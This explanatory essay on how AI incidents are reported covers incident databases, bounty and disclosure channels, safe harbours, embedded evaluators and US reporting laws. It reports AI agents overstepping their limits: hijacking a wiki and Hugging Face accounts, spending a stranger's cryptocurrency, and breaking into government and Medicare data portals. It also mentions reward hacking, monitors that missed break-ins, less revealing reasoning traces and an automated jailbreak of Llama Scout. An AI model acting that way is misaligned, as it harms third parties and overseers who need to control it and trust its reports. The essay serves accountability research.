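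Dalmacija Danas' *AI sve češće ignorira naredbe i zaobilazi zaštitu* reports that the observatory recorded more than 1,600 such cases in 2026, most of them from programmers. In one, an Australian gym member's AI agent removed another person from a waiting list to get its user a morning slot and could not add them back. Programmers who use X are much more likely to appear in this collection than, for example, patients whose hospital uses a faulty model.

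The AI Incident Database has similar gaps. Atherton and McGregor expect it to contain too many cases from wealthy countries, prominent companies and English-language news, and too few that harm marginalised groups or happen inside private organisations. They warn that a lack of records for a country or industry does not show that nothing went wrong there. An MIT project uses a language model to classify the database's entries by type and severity of harm. Its *Harm Taxonomy* also states that voluntary reporting inevitably biases the sample.

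Many entries also lack the details a developer would need to fix the problem. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviewed more than 750 incidents and concluded that editors can't avoid some uncertainty about causes, harms and technical details. For agents, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that investigators get activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools. Usually only the companies involved have this information.

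There seems to be no published case in which an entry in the database led a developer to repair a system. The responses it lists, such as recalls, fines and updated models, are reactions to the incident itself, which the developer has usually heard about from a journalist, a customer or a court before an editor writes the entry.

Prevention is a more plausible use. A company that plans to let a chatbot handle customer accounts could search for cases in which attackers talked such a chatbot into handing over an account. In August 2026, Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton argued on the AI Incident Database's blog that incident data becomes more valuable when people use it to stop incidents from recurring. Some companies may already do this without announcing it, since they would have little reason to. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) says that incident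 reports can also help insurers estimate risks.

### Where to send a report

Someone who finds a fault before it hurts anyone has to work out whom to tell. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting channels and consulted 49 experts. Many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had such channels. The table shows some of the differences between the 12 channels.

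| Channel | Whose systems | What it accepts | Required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, through the bounty platform Bugcrowd | OpenAI's | Vulnerabilities | 4 |
| OpenAI's content form | OpenAI's | Safety incidents | 6–9 |
| Anthropic, through the bounty platform HackerOne | Anthropic's | Vulnerabilities | 5 |
| Google's AI bounty | Google's | Vulnerabilities | 8–9 |
| CERT, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University | Any | Vulnerabilities | 13 |
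| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | Any | Security incidents | 18–20 |
| AI Incident Database | Any | Hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents | 7 |

Only three of the 12 channels accept anonymous reports. A short form is easier to fill in but may leave out what the developer needs. For example, most forms identify the system only by the model's name, although the same model can behave differently on a company's website and inside another company's product.

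Faults that several companies' models share are the hardest to report. Heartbleed needed only one patch to OpenSSL, which everyone who used the library could install, but an attack that works on five companies' chatbots needs a separate report and a separate fix for each company. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors, so a researcher who tells only one company may leave the other four exposed.

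Their remedy, FLARE-AI, is a free program that sends one report to as many developers, agencies and databases as the reporter chooses. It requires six fields and offers up to 30. Several recipients helped design it and have agreed to connect their systems to it. In June 2026 it was still a demonstration version, and Longpre and colleagues had not yet measured whether it increases reporting or speeds up the response. It also can't make companies repair the failures reported to them.

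### Bounties and safe harbours

Bounties give researchers a reason to report faults, but they do not cover every kind. The three company bounties in the table accept vulnerabilities, so the student who found the misread sevens would probably earn nothing from a similar programme. Google accepts three of the four kinds of prompt attack it distinguishes, and directs complaints about harmful content to other channels. Mozilla's programme accepts reports of attacks on any company's system, which makes it more useful for faults that several systems share.

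Testing a chatbot may also break the company's terms of service, for example when a researcher asks for help with a crime to see whether the chatbot will provide it. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) reports that some researchers fear losing their accounts or facing legal action for doing this work or publishing it.

It therefore proposes that the major developers make two promises. A *legal safe harbour* would protect good-faith safety research from lawsuits, and a *technical* one would protect it from account suspension. The technical one matters even if no company sues, because a researcher whose account is suspended halfway through a study can't finish it. Some companies instead offer special access to selected researchers, which lets the companies decide who tests their models.

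Two years later, Longpre and colleagues still called safe harbours "essential" and wrote that a better reporting system would not settle questions of liability. A company's promise also can't override criminal law. If an image generator produces sexual images of children, a researcher may commit an offence just by keeping the evidence, and few of the 12 channels include instructions for that case.

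### Telling the developer first

In *coordinated disclosure*, whoever finds a flaw tells the developer privately and publishes only after there has been time for a fix. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, did something close to this with Anthropic. METR (2026) tested the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, found several new vulnerabilities and gave the company a 26-page report. Some of the vulnerabilities had been patched by the time METR described the exercise publicly in March 2026.

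This success was unusually easy because METR was working with Anthropic and didn't need to find a reporting channel or worry about its account. METR published only a general description, which makes the remaining faults harder to exploit but leaves outsiders unable to check the patches.

Dreadnode's AI agent bypassed the safeguards of Meta's Llama Scout in hundreds of tests. Dreadnode did not contact Meta before publishing the results, and its paper quoted the model's harmful replies word for word. Dheekonda told Help Net Security that the work was "intended primarily for awareness and research demonstration" and that the techniques were already public.

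He has a point, and a delay would also have achieved less than usual because Llama Scout has open weights. But Meta could have used the results to train its next model, and Dreadnode could have left out the harmful replies without weakening its evidence much.

### 17,000 posts on a German wiki

Sometimes the developer already knows about the problem, and the outsider's discovery mainly informs the public. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over DSEwiki, a website for German software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts there. Four of the researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from the site's edit history, and the group published its report on 4 September, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

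OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode. According to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI officials had known about it. The company said it had not considered the episode a security incident and that the behaviour was similar to some it had already reported. On 16 September it published rules for disclosing such cases, along with six new cases.

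In August, OpenAI and two independent firms published technical reports on the July break-in at Hugging Face (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, later found that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and apparently probed the site for weaknesses as early as 13 May.

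OpenAI replied that its report had covered the events of 13 May. Researchers who reviewed the evidence told Reuters that the probing seemed to go beyond what the report described, according to Mint's *‘Jailbreak-like...’: AI's ‘unexpected’ behaviour mounts concerns*. Neither they nor OpenAI found a link to the July break-in. Wiedermann-Moeller thinks OpenAI could have prevented the break-in by noticing the earlier activity. That is possible, but OpenAI would also have had to recognise how serious the activity was.

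OpenAI says it has since blocked its models from the live internet during training and evaluation, and extended its monitoring to all such work. This should keep agents in training off other people's wikis. The block can't be a complete fix, because many customers want agents that can act on the internet. Outsiders also can't test whether it works, because training and evaluation take place inside OpenAI.

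### Nineteen published cases

By 16 October, OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19 cases, most of them from May or June. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that the four newest all happened in June and that OpenAI did not notice three of them until August or September. In one, an agent paid for something with a stranger's cryptocurrency after finding the wallet's details online. In another, an agent got around the access controls of a government website, which OpenAI did not name, and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds.

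Information Age reports in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare data portal in June and that the government was not told until September.

Better disclosure rules alone would not have prevented all these delays, since OpenAI can't report what it hasn't noticed. In the hospital case, its automated check, another AI model that graded the agent's answers, did not consistently flag the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that some agents received rewards in training after exploiting weaknesses in their surroundings, which can teach a model to do so again.

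Misbehaviour may become harder to detect. OpenAI's reports on the wallet and the hospital data rely partly on the reasoning that the agents wrote down as they worked. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI found that the written reasoning of its newer model Astra can reveal substantially less about possible misbehaviour.

OpenAI's staff also choose which cases to publish. Any employee can suggest one, and technical staff decide (Kobie, 2026, *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*). The company gives priority to new kinds of misbehaviour and to findings that challenge assumptions about safety (IT-Online, 2026, *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework*). This is a sensible way to choose cases for other researchers to study, but it can't show how common the misbehaviour is, and OpenAI says its reports should not be used to judge that.

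Marcus (2026), in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, relays an Axios report that OpenAI and other companies have recorded tens of thousands of agent incidents, most with no known real-world harm. Many may be trivial, but nobody outside the companies can check whether the 19 published cases are the most important.

The public also has no access to some of the systems involved. According to Axios, the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was a research model that OpenAI used only internally. Outsiders could not have run a scanner on it, and only OpenAI could have entered it in a public contest.

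Independent lists of incidents depend on what the companies publish. The 24 cases from public sources in METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* all come from the developers themselves, 21 from Anthropic's reports on its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. The difference may only mean that Anthropic published more detail, so it doesn't show that Anthropic's models misbehave seven times as often. If readers treat such counts as a safety ranking, companies have a reason to publish less.

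### Evaluators inside the companies

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began giving selected outsiders more access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms for six METR employees who now have desks at Anthropic. They can see roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams see, except for customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can remove certain narrow kinds of passages. METR may say publicly that it disagrees with a removal, but not what the passage contained.

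This is far more than evaluators usually get. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators often have limited access, little information and not much time. Anthropic's other evaluators still have less freedom. SecureBio, which reviews biological risks, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs approval to publish.

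In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares its arrangement with independent evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, and admits that the comparison is imperfect. Unlike Anthropic, a bank can't choose its examiner or negotiate what the examiner may publish. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its talks, and OpenAI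 said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

Even with good terms, these evaluators can't replace public scrutiny. Their strongest protection is the right to object publicly to a removal, but an objection puts pressure on a company only if journalists, researchers or politicians take it up. Their staff is also limited. Six people at Anthropic can't check everything its agents do on other people's websites, where someone like Wiedermann-Moeller may find the traces first.

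Embedded evaluators, however, can see internal logs and unreleased models that no volunteer can. When outsiders find strange activity on a website, an embedded evaluator could check the company's explanation against the logs. Until now, outsiders have mostly had to trust that explanation.

### Reports required by law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and protects employees who report dangers. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require such reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The act applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

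These deadlines are much shorter than the months OpenAI took to disclose many of its cases, but the duties cover only serious incidents. Under SB 53, a loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer counts if this materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. The posts on DSEwiki would probably not have qualified.

The Californian reports also go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, not the public. SB 53 exempts them from public-records requests, and the office will publish only an anonymised summary each year, starting in 2027. Confidentiality may make companies more candid, and keeps details of unrepaired faults from attackers. But another company whose model has the same fault would learn little from an anonymised summary, and might have to wait a year for it.

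The laws rely on companies to notice incidents and judge correctly whether they are serious enough to report. If a company gets this wrong, officials will probably find out only from an employee or from outsiders who publish their findings.
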